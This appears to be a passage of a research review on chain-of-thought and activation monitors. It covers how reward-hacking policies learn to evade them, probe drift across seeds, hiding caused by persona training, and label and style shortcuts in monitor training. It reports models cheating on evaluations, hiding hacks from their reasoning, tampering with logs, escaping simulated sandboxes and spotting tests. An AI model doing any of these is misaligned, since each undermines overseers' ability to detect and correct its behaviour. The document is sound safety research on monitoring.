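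The probe suppressed hacking on both the old and new seeds, but drift averaged 0.0 on repeats of the old seeds and −0.32 on the new ones (confidence interval −0.36 to −0.27). A probe trained on unrelated examples of deception had shown similar drift, at −0.24. The model, the loophole and the kind of problem were the same, so changing the seed was enough to remove the advantage of training the probe on this environment.

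This strongly supports the blind-spot view for probes, because knowledge from a few runs did not make the probe robust on others. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must be extremely specific to a run to prevent evasion altogether. Repeating each run to build a probe for it would usually cost too much in real training.

The drift on the new seeds did not conceal any widespread hacking, however. Another of their runs suggests that it may have reduced false alarms instead. In that run, the policy never hacked, but a very sensitive probe initially flagged about 60% of its responses. During training, the policy's internal states drifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, which made the probe more accurate. But the same drift could later lower the probe's score on a real hack.

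Runs also differ in whether they lead to hacking. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard coding problems ended in hacking, but only six in ten did on easier problems. Even when the researchers used the true labels to discard every successful hack from training, four of ten runs still learned to hack. The training data still contained failed attempts to cheat and correct programs that also replaced the tests, and these sustained the hacking. Two monitored runs can therefore differ for reasons other than how well their policies evade the monitor.

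#### The same monitor reading for very different behaviour

Zhou and Tao's six policies wrote reasoning, so their results apply more directly to reasoning traces. The monitor cut each trace short, had a frozen copy of the policy answer from the fragment, and checked how often that answer matched the program the policy submitted. An early match counted as suspicious because the usual hack, hard-coding the answer to a visible test, requires no reasoning. One version cut the trace at five points, and another used less compute by cutting it only after the first quarter.

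Each version supplied the penalty in three runs that differed only in seed. The researchers then collected 128 attempts from each final policy. The median monitor score was zero in every run.

| Monitor version | Seed | Hacks | Programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
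| One cut | 1 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cut | 2 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The average scores were no more helpful than the medians. With five cuts, they stayed between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. With one cut, a developer who chose the run with the lowest average would have picked the policy that hacked in 93% of attempts. It averaged 0.020, while the two that hacked far less averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

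A low score was easy to reach because the penalty applied only to attempts that settled on an answer earlier than the average for the same problem, so it disappeared once all attempts settled equally late. The lowest score may be harder to reach with other monitors. Some of the labels are also uncertain. In the second five-cut run to turn to hacking, 86 of the 113 apparent hacks were not stored answers, and the researchers did not establish what they were. The contrast does not depend on that run, because 119 of the 120 hacks in the other five-cut run that turned to hacking were stored answers.

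One policy began hacking frequently only at step 96 of 120, so the runs with less hacking might have done the same with longer training. Three runs per version are also too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

#### Checking behaviour outside the monitor

Zhou and Tao also applied an activation probe that they had not used to train these six policies. When they ran the policies' text through a model trained without a monitor, the average probe scores were between 0.56 and 0.69 for the three policies that mostly hacked and between 0.10 and 0.25 for the other three. When they used each policy's own internal states instead, the two groups' scores overlapped.

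They conclude that the probe's averages do not reliably identify which policies hack. The separate model's scores did divide the six policies correctly, which suggests that a held-out monitor can sometimes detect what the target monitor misses. But with only six, a correct division would happen by chance one time in 20. The probe's input also ran to the end of the submitted code, so it may have responded to the code rather than the reasoning.

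The held-out tests gave a much clearer answer, and Zhou and Tao argue that developers who train against a monitor always need a behavioural check like this, separate from the monitor. When the differences are this large, the check can be small. Running held-out tests on ten attempts per policy would almost always distinguish a policy that hacks 15% of the time from one that hacks 90% of the time. The check has to stay out of the reward, and a developer who repeatedly keeps whichever run passes it will gradually weaken it, because some of those runs will have passed for the wrong reasons.

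Because runs vary, the hiding checkpoint's 654 undetected hacks are also limited as a test of new monitors. If a new monitor caught 80% of them, the standard error would be only about 1.6 percentage points, but that measures the uncertainty for this one policy. The monitor might catch nearly all the hacks from the next run or almost none.

A collection of 50 hacks from each of 13 runs would be about the same size and would reveal this variation. Anyone who trains a monitor on it should also hold out whole runs for testing, because if traces from one policy appear in both the training and test sets, the monitor can score well by learning patterns specific to that policy.

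## Do the traces resemble hiding that arises without evasion training?

A collection drawn from many training runs would still contain only hiding that researchers produced with a monitor penalty. Developers mostly worry about models that nobody penalised in this way. A monitor's score on the collection helps them only if the two kinds of hiding are alike. They can differ on four counts:

- **Cause:** what led the model to leave the misbehaviour out of its reasoning, such as a penalty, some other reward, an instruction or a habit.
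- **Form:** what the trace contains instead, such as ordinary work on the task, a false explanation or nothing at all.
- **Need for written reasoning:** whether the model has to write out steps in order to misbehave.
- **Scale:** how capable the model is, including whether it can tell that someone is monitoring it.

A reasoning monitor scores only text, so identical traces get identical scores whatever caused them. The form of the traces therefore matters most when testing a monitor. Cause, scale and the need for written reasoning matter mainly because they affect that form, although cause also matters to anyone who wants to infer intent.

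### Training that never penalises the reasoning

Policies can hide hacks even when no monitor is involved. Yan and Hewitt's did so when a flawed reward applied only to their outputs. Training against a monitor that reads only outputs can also lead to hidden misbehaviour, although OpenAI proposed it in 2025 as a way to keep traces monitorable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A policy that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. The reward can also reinforce safe-looking reasoning directly, because each output depends on the trace before it.

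Suppose half of a policy's traces mention a shortcut, and the output monitor passes 60% of the outputs that follow those traces and 90% of the others. If a passed output earns 1 point and a failed one earns 0, the average reward is 0.75. Attempts whose traces don't mention the shortcut average 0.9, so the update makes such traces more common, even though no grader has read them. This does no harm if the policy has stopped taking the shortcut, but if its outputs only look safe, it has learned to hide the shortcut in both its traces and its outputs.

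The researchers also introduce two mitigations that achieved a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than ordinary training did.

With output supervision, as with a monitor penalty, the policy gets more reward after innocent-looking reasoning. However, output supervision doesn't train the policy to adapt to the mistakes of a particular reasoning monitor.

There is also some evidence that different causes make traces less informative in similar ways. *Monitorability Is Trainable* applied the same repair to three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. One model had learned to compress its reasoning, another was the hiding checkpoint, and the third had read documents about a monitor during training. But the improvement does not show that the three models' traces looked alike, because the repair rewards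 any trace that makes the output easier to predict and so might help with almost any kind of uninformative reasoning.

### Persona training

Yong and colleagues produced hiding without any reward or penalty. They fine-tuned models on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different characters. The examples involved no monitor evasion and no malicious characters. The models still became better at controlling their reasoning in general. On an existing benchmark, they more often followed instructions about the form of their traces, such as putting "meow" between all the other words.

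The researchers then gave a model a main task and a covert side task, such as a mathematics problem and a coding task. A monitor, GPT-5.5, read the main task and the trace and looked for evidence of the side task. The researchers set the alarm threshold separately for each model, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows results for gpt-oss-20b. The recall estimates in the last column assume that the false-positive rate was exactly 5%.

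| Model | Told to hide? | g-mean² | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.94 | 99% |
| Persona-trained | No | 0.68 | 72% |
| Persona-trained | Yes | 0.22 | 23% |

When the model was not told to hide, persona training raised the share of side tasks the monitor missed from about 1% to about 28%. The persona-trained model wrote shorter traces, but it was still harder to monitor when the researchers compared traces of similar length. The original model changed relatively little when told to hide, probably because it had little control over its reasoning.

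This hiding resembles the kind produced by evasion training, though its cause is quite different. Transcripts suggest that the persona-trained model did the side task and left it out of its reasoning. In one email-filtering task, a larger model with the same training deleted messages through a tool while its reasoning discussed only the main task. Without persona training, the larger model discussed the deletions openly.

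Despite this similarity, the persona-trained model had not learned to misbehave. The prompt gave it the side task, so the experiment shows how a model might conceal an assigned task, rather than how it would come to cheat by itself. Yong and colleagues also did not find out why a change of voice led to wider control, or test whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

#### Prompts that ask for openness

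Control over reasoning can also make a model easier to monitor. When Yong and colleagues asked the persona-trained model to write out its reasoning about any hidden task or outside influence, monitorability generally rose. It returned to about the original model's level on science questions with a planted hint, and exceeded that level on another set of questions with planted cues. It fell slightly only on a test in which the cue was advice from the model's memory.

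These prompts worked on a model that had never lost reward for being open. Evasion training rewards a model for leaving out what the prompts ask for, so an evasion-trained model might respond less well to them. A developer also has to know roughly what to ask about. Still, a trace that becomes revealing after a simple request differs from the hiding checkpoint's traces, which researchers improved only by further training. A test collection would be more useful if it recorded whether each model responds to such requests.

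### What appears in place of the misbehaviour

Evasion-trained policies often write fairly full reasoning, as on Anwar and colleagues' mathematics task, whereas frontier models that cheat unprompted often simply act without writing about it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, running each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which works out at about 11% overall. Without being asked to cheat, the models looked up answers online, attacked systems outside the task and got around network restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often didn't reason about the cheating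 in their traces, and some wrote hardly anything for that step. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone.

A monitor that treats this kind of silence as suspicious can raise many false alarms. Anwar and colleagues could instruct their monitor to flag thin explanations because their policies were supposed to explain a single answer, but an agent takes many steps and chooses how much to write about each. If an agent takes 200 actions, writes nothing about 80, and cheats in one of those 80, a monitor that flags every unexplained action catches the cheat but also raises 79 false alarms. Traces of evasion-trained models on short exercises don't train a monitor to tell that cheat from the other unexplained actions.

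AISI's cases also have weaker labels because AISI relied on an automated monitor and manual review. The Decoder notes that the rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. The best-hidden cases are the most likely to be missing, so comparing evasion-trained traces with known examples of natural hiding will tend to make natural hiding look more obvious than it is.

#### False explanations and omitted hints

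Natural hiding can also look much more like the evasion-trained mathematics traces. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often invented justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints. A reader would see an argument for the answer, much as the traces given to Anwar and colleagues' monitor looked like serious attempts at the problem.

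However, a model that doesn't mention a hint isn't always hiding it. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint-mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. The label "the trace does not mention the cause" therefore covers both traces with no evidence of the cause and traces in which a careful reader could find some.

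#### A monitor that did worse with the reasoning

Exame reports that in an AISI security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor and reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. By contrast, OpenAI's earlier study of 24 environments found that access to reasoning helped in almost every setting.

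Exame attributes the figures to an OpenAI system card, which gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the monitor judged the same records once in each condition, these percentages require at least 37 records, and with 37, a gap of 32 points would be about three standard errors. The evidence would be weaker if many of the records came from nearly identical runs. The missing false-positive rates are a bigger problem. If the monitor also raised far fewer false alarms when it saw the reasoning, it may have become less likely to flag any record, rather than worse at telling violations from innocent actions.

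Plausible reasoning might have led the monitor to drop a correct suspicion, which would closely resemble what happens with evasion-trained traces. The additional text might also have distracted the monitor, or the two models might share blind spots because they come from the same family, a risk that AISI raises. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Using a monitor from another developer would have helped to separate these explanations.

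If a monitor is tested on only the reasoning in evasion-trained traces, researchers cannot tell whether that reasoning would weaken a monitor that also sees the actions. If the collection also included the programs, researchers could compare a monitor's recall with and without the trace.

### Misbehaviour that takes little reasoning

Models without evasion training, like those with it, seem to find simple misbehaviour easiest to hide. Yong and colleagues reversed their coding tasks so that the hidden task was the hard one. When the hidden task came from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, the monitor did well with every model, even when the models were told to hide the task. With easier coding problems, hiding worked mainly in short traces.

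Longer agent tasks showed the same pattern. A persona-trained version of Kimi-K2.6 that was not told to hide had monitorability (g-mean²) approaching 1.0 on the side tasks that took the most steps. Telling it to hide reduced monitorability mostly in shorter runs. The model without persona training was easy to monitor throughout, although its successful runs were mostly long.

OpenAI found a similar limit in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI therefore suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) likewise reports that the model cannot yet consistently hide its methods on more complicated problems.

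In this respect, evasion-trained traces are a fairly good match for what frontier models can hide now, but the range of tasks that models can do with little written reasoning is growing quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, which found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

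One of these is how much a model can do without writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AISI report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in its head that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. At the rate Redwood Research estimated in December 2025, such an increase would take about two years. Forty minutes is also well above the 16 that Redwood's trends implied for a model capable of 40-hour software projects. The AISI and Redwood estimates may not use comparable problems or people, however.

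#### What raises the limit

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) studied OpenAI's training choices and found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts the next piece of text better. Some architecture changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its internal results through the same layers several times, so it can do more steps in sequence before it writes anything.

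Developers want lower perplexity and looping because both make models more capable, and neither involves a monitor. Both also widen the range of misdeeds that a model can commit with no sign in its chain of thought, without making it more inclined to hide them. A collection of traces from a 7-billion-parameter policy will therefore cover a shrinking share of those misdeeds.

AISI found that complexity also limits what models can hide in their actions. It had models try to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that, in the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. But the monitor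 caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

### How far frontier models control their reasoning

An evasion-trained policy needs many rounds of reward before it hides well, whereas a model with enough control over its reasoning could hide on request. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities published a test of this control in 13 models. They asked each model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Press accounts agree that the lowest score was 0.1% but differ on the highest. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports about 15.4%, while The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and says most models scored below 10%. The same models followed instructions about their final outputs between 37.8% and 69.3%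 of the time.

OpenAI considered the low scores encouraging, but newer models soon scored much higher. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's test results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Longer traces still help monitors, since recent models struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, according to AISI.

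The causes of this growth are unclear. The March researchers found that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers reduced control more than tenfold. But Pachocki and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. If so, results from training one small model will not reliably predict what happens in a frontier run.

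Greater control does not necessarily lead to more hiding. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Pachocki and colleagues describe both control and the ability to reason without writing as imperfect proxies for monitorability. The persona experiment gives stronger evidence that the link can be causal, because the researchers compared the same model before and after training. But the training could also have changed other habits, so control alone may not explain the difference.

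The trade publication Forkast reports that when researchers explicitly asked GPT-6 Astra to hide, a monitor reading only the reasoning had a recall below 11%, compared with nearly 100% for the model's predecessor. That is not far from the 1.4% for the hiding checkpoint. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

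GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also became less informative, though nobody asked it to evade anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as attributing the model's lower scores on the company's standard tests to traces that contain less incriminating information than those of earlier models. Many traces from evasion-trained models also contain little evidence.

### An early version of frontier hiding, or a different kind?

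The main reason to treat small-model traces as an early version of hiding by frontier models is that both leave simple misbehaviour out of the reasoning. Researchers trained small models to keep easy hacks out of their reasoning, and a frontier model can now do much the same when told to. In both cases, the monitor finds little because the model writes little about the misbehaviour. A monitor that fails on the small model's traces therefore has a weakness that a frontier model could already exploit on simple tasks.

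The resemblance is weaker for models that adjust their behaviour to the situation. Anwar and colleagues did not tell their policies about the monitor, and the policies learned their habits from the reward. According to Financial Express, GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less when researchers told it they were monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning at all, only commands to its tools. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

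This affects what a test can predict. A researcher can sample a policy with a fixed habit at any time and expect similar traces. If a model writes differently when it suspects a test, its traces from the test may not resemble those from ordinary use. Exame reports that six models voiced such a suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one OpenAI test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. This does not show that the models behaved differently in the two settings, but it means they could have. A small policy that always hides gives a monitor no examples of such a difference.

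Much serious misbehaviour by frontier models has been fairly open so far. When GPT-6 Astra simulated attacks on software suppliers in AISI's tests, it often acknowledged the task's limits in its reasoning before exceeding them. Agents running on OpenAI's models also tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网, their reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that GPT-6 Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

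This record is reassuring about the cases people have found, but open cases are easier to find than hidden ones. AISI's Jordan Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that oversight is currently decent and that people can usually discover hidden goals a model is aware of. But Taylor also suspects that researchers may be working in "easy-mode", because future models could be more aware of their situation and better at subverting oversight.

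For now, traces from evasion-trained models look much more like instructed hiding on simple tasks than like the steps in a long agent run where the agent writes nothing before it acts. A monitor's low score on these traces is therefore more informative than a high one. A low score reveals a weakness that already matters when frontier models are told to hide their reasoning, but a monitor with a high score could still miss an agent that acts silently.

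## Do monitors trained on such traces detect more?

A search of recent preprints found no experiment that trains a reasoning monitor on traces from models trained to evade monitors and then tests it on a newly trained evasive model. This test matters because training a monitor on the traces it missed is worth doing only if it then catches hidden hacks by policies it has never seen. Existing results cover easier versions of the problem, in which monitors learned from prompted hacks or read reasoning that another model had rewritten.

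### From prompted hacks to learned ones

Prompting a model to cheat is the easiest way to collect labelled hacks, and Jiang and colleagues collected their 173,561 coding attempts this way. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, up to three turns to solve each competitive programming problem. They told it to pass the visible tests "by any means necessary". On problems where it could not edit the tests, they also told it that a program could recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts from the final files and the test results, and a simple rule labelled the rest. A person who checked 305 of the labels agreed with 97% of them.

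The monitors that learned from these labels did not read a reasoning trace, so the results apply to reasoning monitors only by analogy.

To check whether the monitors depended on the prompt, the researchers removed the encouragement to cheat and collected new attempts. They did not retrain the monitors or change the alarm thresholds, which had given 1% false positives on the original test set. The ranges in the table cover six monitors.

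| Test files | Attempts that cheated | Cheating attempts flagged | Honest attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 37 of 4,000 | 70–86% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Editable | 593 of 3,040 | 76–96% | 1.5–3.0% |

When the tests were read-only, one of the monitors caught about 27 of the 37 cheats and raised about four false alarms, so most of its alarms were right even though cheating was rare.

The researchers also applied one monitor, again without retraining, to 3,463 passing solutions from reinforcement learning. It scored a random cheating solution above a random honest one 98.9% of the time. The figure was still 98.0% on the 2,132 solutions that contained none of a list of telltale words, which suggests the monitor had not just learned to notice confessions. That was a risk because 93% of the cheating solutions in the original read-only test data named the shortcut in a comment.

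This is good evidence that a monitor trained on prompted hacks can catch hacks learned in reinforcement learning, although the policies there had the same permissive instructions. The high average also hides the cases that matter most here, the hacks that escape the monitor. In runs with a monitor penalty, the target monitor gave a low score to 109 of 963 cheating solutions. Their scores were also ambiguous on a separate monitor, which looked at the words that the internal states suggested. It gave these 109 an average of +0.4, roughly midway between its averages for the cheats that the target monitor caught (+3.4) and for honest solutions (−3.3).

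Monitors also need training examples of the kind of cheating they are meant to catch. Jiang and colleagues trained monitors only on problems with editable tests, where cheating mostly meant changing the tests. On problems with read-only tests, these monitors ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one between 59% and 96% of the time, depending on their design. Adding examples of hard-coded answers to the training data raised every design to at least 99.5%. Most traces from evasion-trained models so far come from short exercises, so a monitor that learns from them may not recognise an agent that tampers with its logs. Wong and colleagues' probe for invented facts had a similar problem and missed most of the hacks that emerged during training.

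### What the labels teach

Monitors trained on the same attempts can learn different things if the labels differ. Jiang and colleagues' monitors were far better at detecting attempts to cheat on problems with editable tests when the labels marked attempts to cheat rather than successful exploits. The number of examples could explain part of the gap, because the editable problems in the training set contained 11,003 attempts to cheat but only 294 successes. The researchers repeated the comparison with 294 positive examples of each kind from the same problems. A monitor of internal states ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one 94% of the time when trained on labels for attempts, and 44% of the time when trained on labels for successes. For a probe that reads the internal states after an added question about honesty, the figures were 99% and 18%.

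Monitors trained on successes could still tell a successful cheat from an honest pass. They failed on cheats that didn't work, because the training data labelled such cheats as innocent. Leaving the failed cheats out of the training data helped only partly, which suggests the monitors had also learned to recognise success itself. The effect was much smaller on problems with read-only tests, where some monitors did almost equally well with either label.

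The usual label for evasion-trained traces on coding exercises identifies only successful cheating, since it requires a program to pass the visible tests and fail a held-out one. This makes little difference for the hiding checkpoint, because only 19 of its 768 attempts failed a visible test. It would matter more for a weaker policy or a harder set of problems, where many attempts to cheat would fail and enter the training data as innocent examples.

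Label errors can do more damage when a monitor supplies a training penalty than a static test would suggest. Jiang and colleagues first labelled only part of their collection individually, then went back and found 8,413 more attempts to cheat. Refitting the honesty probe on the completed labels raised its ranking score only from 0.985 to 0.993. But when each version supplied the penalty over long training runs, policies late in training produced honest passing solutions in about 6% of attempts with the older probe and about 26% with the refitted one. Many policies penalised by the older probe had stopped submitting any program at all.

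### Training against a monitor built from prompted hacks

A retrained monitor may also have to keep working when a policy is trained against it. Jiang and colleagues' monitor of internal states did so when the penalty for detected cheating was strong. That penalty nearly eliminated cheating and raised honest passes from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. The strength of the penalty mattered as much as the monitor's accuracy. With a penalty one-twentieth as large, 81% of passing solutions still involved cheating, because a detected cheat could receive a higher reward than an honest failure.

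A simpler monitor, a text classifier that scored a program by the words it contained, ranked cheating attempts as more suspicious than honest ones about 95% of the time in ordinary testing. When the researchers used it as a strong penalty, it did well at first, but by step 240 it usually scored the policies' cheating solutions as less suspicious than honest work, ranking them correctly only 14% of the time. It gave 339 of 344 cheating solutions from the later part of training a score below one half, and cheating rose back to 46% of passing solutions in training.

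The monitor of internal states, which had played no part in these runs, flagged 96% of the 339. A small classifier that checked whether the program contained the expected outputs scored 89% of them above one half, but also 17% of honest solutions. Neither monitor had been trained on examples from models that had learned to evade monitoring. The policies had changed the wording that the text classifier relied on but left other evidence in place, so a monitor that used that evidence could detect the cheating without such training.

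This result supports both the blind-spot view and the other-uses view, because the surviving evidence was in the program and the internal states. It is less certain than the counts suggest, since a few runs produced most of the 344 solutions. Those solutions would have been suitable for training a second text classifier, but none of the penalties that Jiang and colleagues report uses such a classifier, so it is unknown whether the classifier would have detected more if it had been trained on the solutions it missed.

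A reasoning trace may not offer the same second chance, because it can leave the cheat out altogether.

### OwlSight and rewritten traces

OwlSight, the 4-billion-parameter monitor fine-tuned by Yan and colleagues, receives a task, a reasoning trace and a description of what to look for. The description can be specific, such as whether a particular hint changed the answer, or broad, such as whether the monitored model gave in to outside pressure. OwlSight was trained on 17,812 such queries about 8,796 traces, in 11 categories ranging from reward hacking to privacy leaks.

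The researchers labelled sycophancy, deliberate underperformance and instruction following by outcome. For most other categories, a model or a person judged what the trace showed, and for reward hacking the researchers used a mixture of the two methods. Labels that depend on the trace have the weakness that Smith and colleagues describe. They count misbehaviour as innocent if it leaves no sign in the trace, so a monitor can't learn from them to find hidden cases.

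With fine-grained descriptions, OwlSight's average g-mean², on a scale from 0 to 100, was 69.57, compared with 68.25 for the best prompted model. With coarse descriptions, the scores were 66.80 and 55.09, so fine-tuning helped mostly when the description was coarse. Some of the gain may come from calibration, since the researchers chose OwlSight's threshold using validation data, while the prompted models answered yes or no.

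The results for reward hacking were much weaker. The table compares OwlSight with two monitors that the researchers trained from different base models on the same data, and with the best score by any prompted general-purpose model.

| Monitor | Fine-grained | Coarse-grained |
|---|---|---|
| OwlSight (Qwen3.5-4B) | 18.0 | 40.9 |
| Same training, Qwen3.5-9B | 35.7 | 18.8 |
| Same training, Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 43.2 |
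| Best prompted model | 40.6 | 57.6 |

A coin toss would score 25. A monitor that scored below that could still have learned something, because OwlSight used one threshold for all 11 categories and it may have suited reward hacking badly. But the scores vary so much between base models that the monitors evidently did not learn a stable way to recognise these hacks from the training data. The test was also demanding, because the training traces for reward hacking came from a DeepSeek model, while most of the models that produced the test traces were different, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and so were the tasks.

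#### Performance on less explicit reasoning

Yan and colleagues also tested OwlSight on traces in which the signs of misbehaviour were less explicit. They told another model to rewrite each trace in more neutral language while keeping its meaning, its answer and the dependencies between its steps. They did not train OwlSight on any rewritten traces or change its threshold.

| Category | Description | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
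|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | Fine | 69.57 | 63.47 |
| Average of all 11 | Coarse | 66.80 | 56.35 |
| Sycophancy | Fine | 74.67 | 34.02 |
| Sycophancy | Coarse | 74.67 | 28.94 |
| Reward hacking | Fine | 7.50 | 10.00 |
| Reward hacking | Coarse | 38.48 | 40.51 |

(The scores for reward hacking on the original traces are lower here than in the paper's main comparison.)

The averages fell by 6 and 10 points, but very unevenly. Sycophancy alone accounts for more than half of the drop with fine-grained descriptions and about 40% with coarse ones. OwlSight had apparently relied on explicit references to the outside pressure, and it lost more than half its score when those became less obvious. Reward hacking scores did not fall, but the fine-grained score was only 7.5 to begin with, so it could not have fallen far.

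None of this shows how OwlSight would perform on evasion-trained traces. The rewriting model was told to preserve the reasoning, so the evidence should still have been there in a less obvious form, whereas a policy trained with a monitor penalty can omit it altogether. The rewriter also received no reward for fooling OwlSight, so its rewrites were not optimised to exploit that monitor's particular mistakes. A policy in training gets thousands of chances to find them. The fall of 6 to 10 points is therefore more likely to understate than overstate the drop that real evasion would cause.

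### The style shortcut

A monitor trained on traces from evasion-trained models can also score well by learning which model wrote each trace. Suppose a researcher uses the 654 undetected hacks from the hiding checkpoint as positive examples and 654 honest traces from a different model as negative ones. The two models' traces probably differ in length, common phrases and layout. Those differences are the easiest way to separate the examples, so the monitor may learn nothing about hacking.

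If it identifies the writer correctly 98% of the time, it gets the following results:

| Test set | Hacks flagged | Innocent traces flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| New traces from the same two models | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Hacks and honest work, both by the hiding checkpoint | 98% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Hacks and honest work, both by a new evader with different habits | 2% | 2% | 0.02 |

Randomly splitting the collection into training and test sets would produce the result in the first row, which looks like a great success.

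Policies trained against a monitor can develop recognisable habits. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the smallest policy in its experiments began nearly all its responses with the same opening, including many that were truthful. A monitor could identify that policy from those few words without being any better at detecting lies.

Some published monitors were trained on labels of this kind. According to Jiang and colleagues, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Patrick Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) labels each response by whether a hacking model or a control model wrote it. Wilhelm and colleagues report that internal states often reveal reward hacking even when the text looks harmless. That may well be right, but labels based on which model wrote a response cannot fully separate signs of hacking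 from other traits of the hacking model.

#### Other ways to give the label away

Besides the writer, the way a dataset was assembled can reveal the label. Jiang and colleagues found such a leak in one of their own classifiers, which compared the original tests with the final ones. On problems with read-only tests, it should have done no better than guessing, and it scored 0.500. A version with one more feature scored 0.883. That feature was present only for attempts the researchers had sent to the judge, so the classifier had learned how they assembled the dataset. They discarded that classifier.

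Combining datasets creates a similar risk. *RH-Detect* (2026) brings together 92,761 examples from eleven public collections, each with its own labels and format. If most hacks came in one format and most honest work in another, a monitor could learn to recognize the formats instead of the hacks. The benchmark converts all examples to a common structure and records the source of each, so researchers can train a monitor on some collections and test it on others.

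#### Negative examples from the same policy

The best protection is to use the same policy's honest attempts at the same problem as negative examples. The monitor then can't use the writer or the task to tell which attempts are hacks. Jiang and colleagues scored their monitors on such comparisons, and 239 of their 315 test problems had both honest and hacking attempts.

Evasion-trained policies hack so often that such pairs are hard to find. The hiding checkpoint made four attempts at each of 192 problems, and 105 of its 768 attempts were not hacks. The number of problems with both a hack and an honest attempt could be anywhere from 1 to 105, depending on how those 105 attempts were spread across the problems. A researcher could take more samples from the problems where the policy's behaviour varies, or use earlier checkpoints that hacked less. If earlier checkpoints are used, the hacks and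 the honest attempts should come from the same ones, or the monitor could learn to recognise the stage of training instead of the hacking.

As a related safeguard, Yan and colleagues had OwlSight score each trace against two descriptions, only one of which applied. A monitor that recognised only which model wrote the trace would give both the same score. OwlSight scored the correct description higher 94% to 100% of the time in the five categories tested, which did not include reward hacking. But sabotage traces scored 0.83 on average for an objective the model was not pursuing, compared with 1.00 for the one it was, so OwlSight seemed to give high scores to anything that looked like sabotage.

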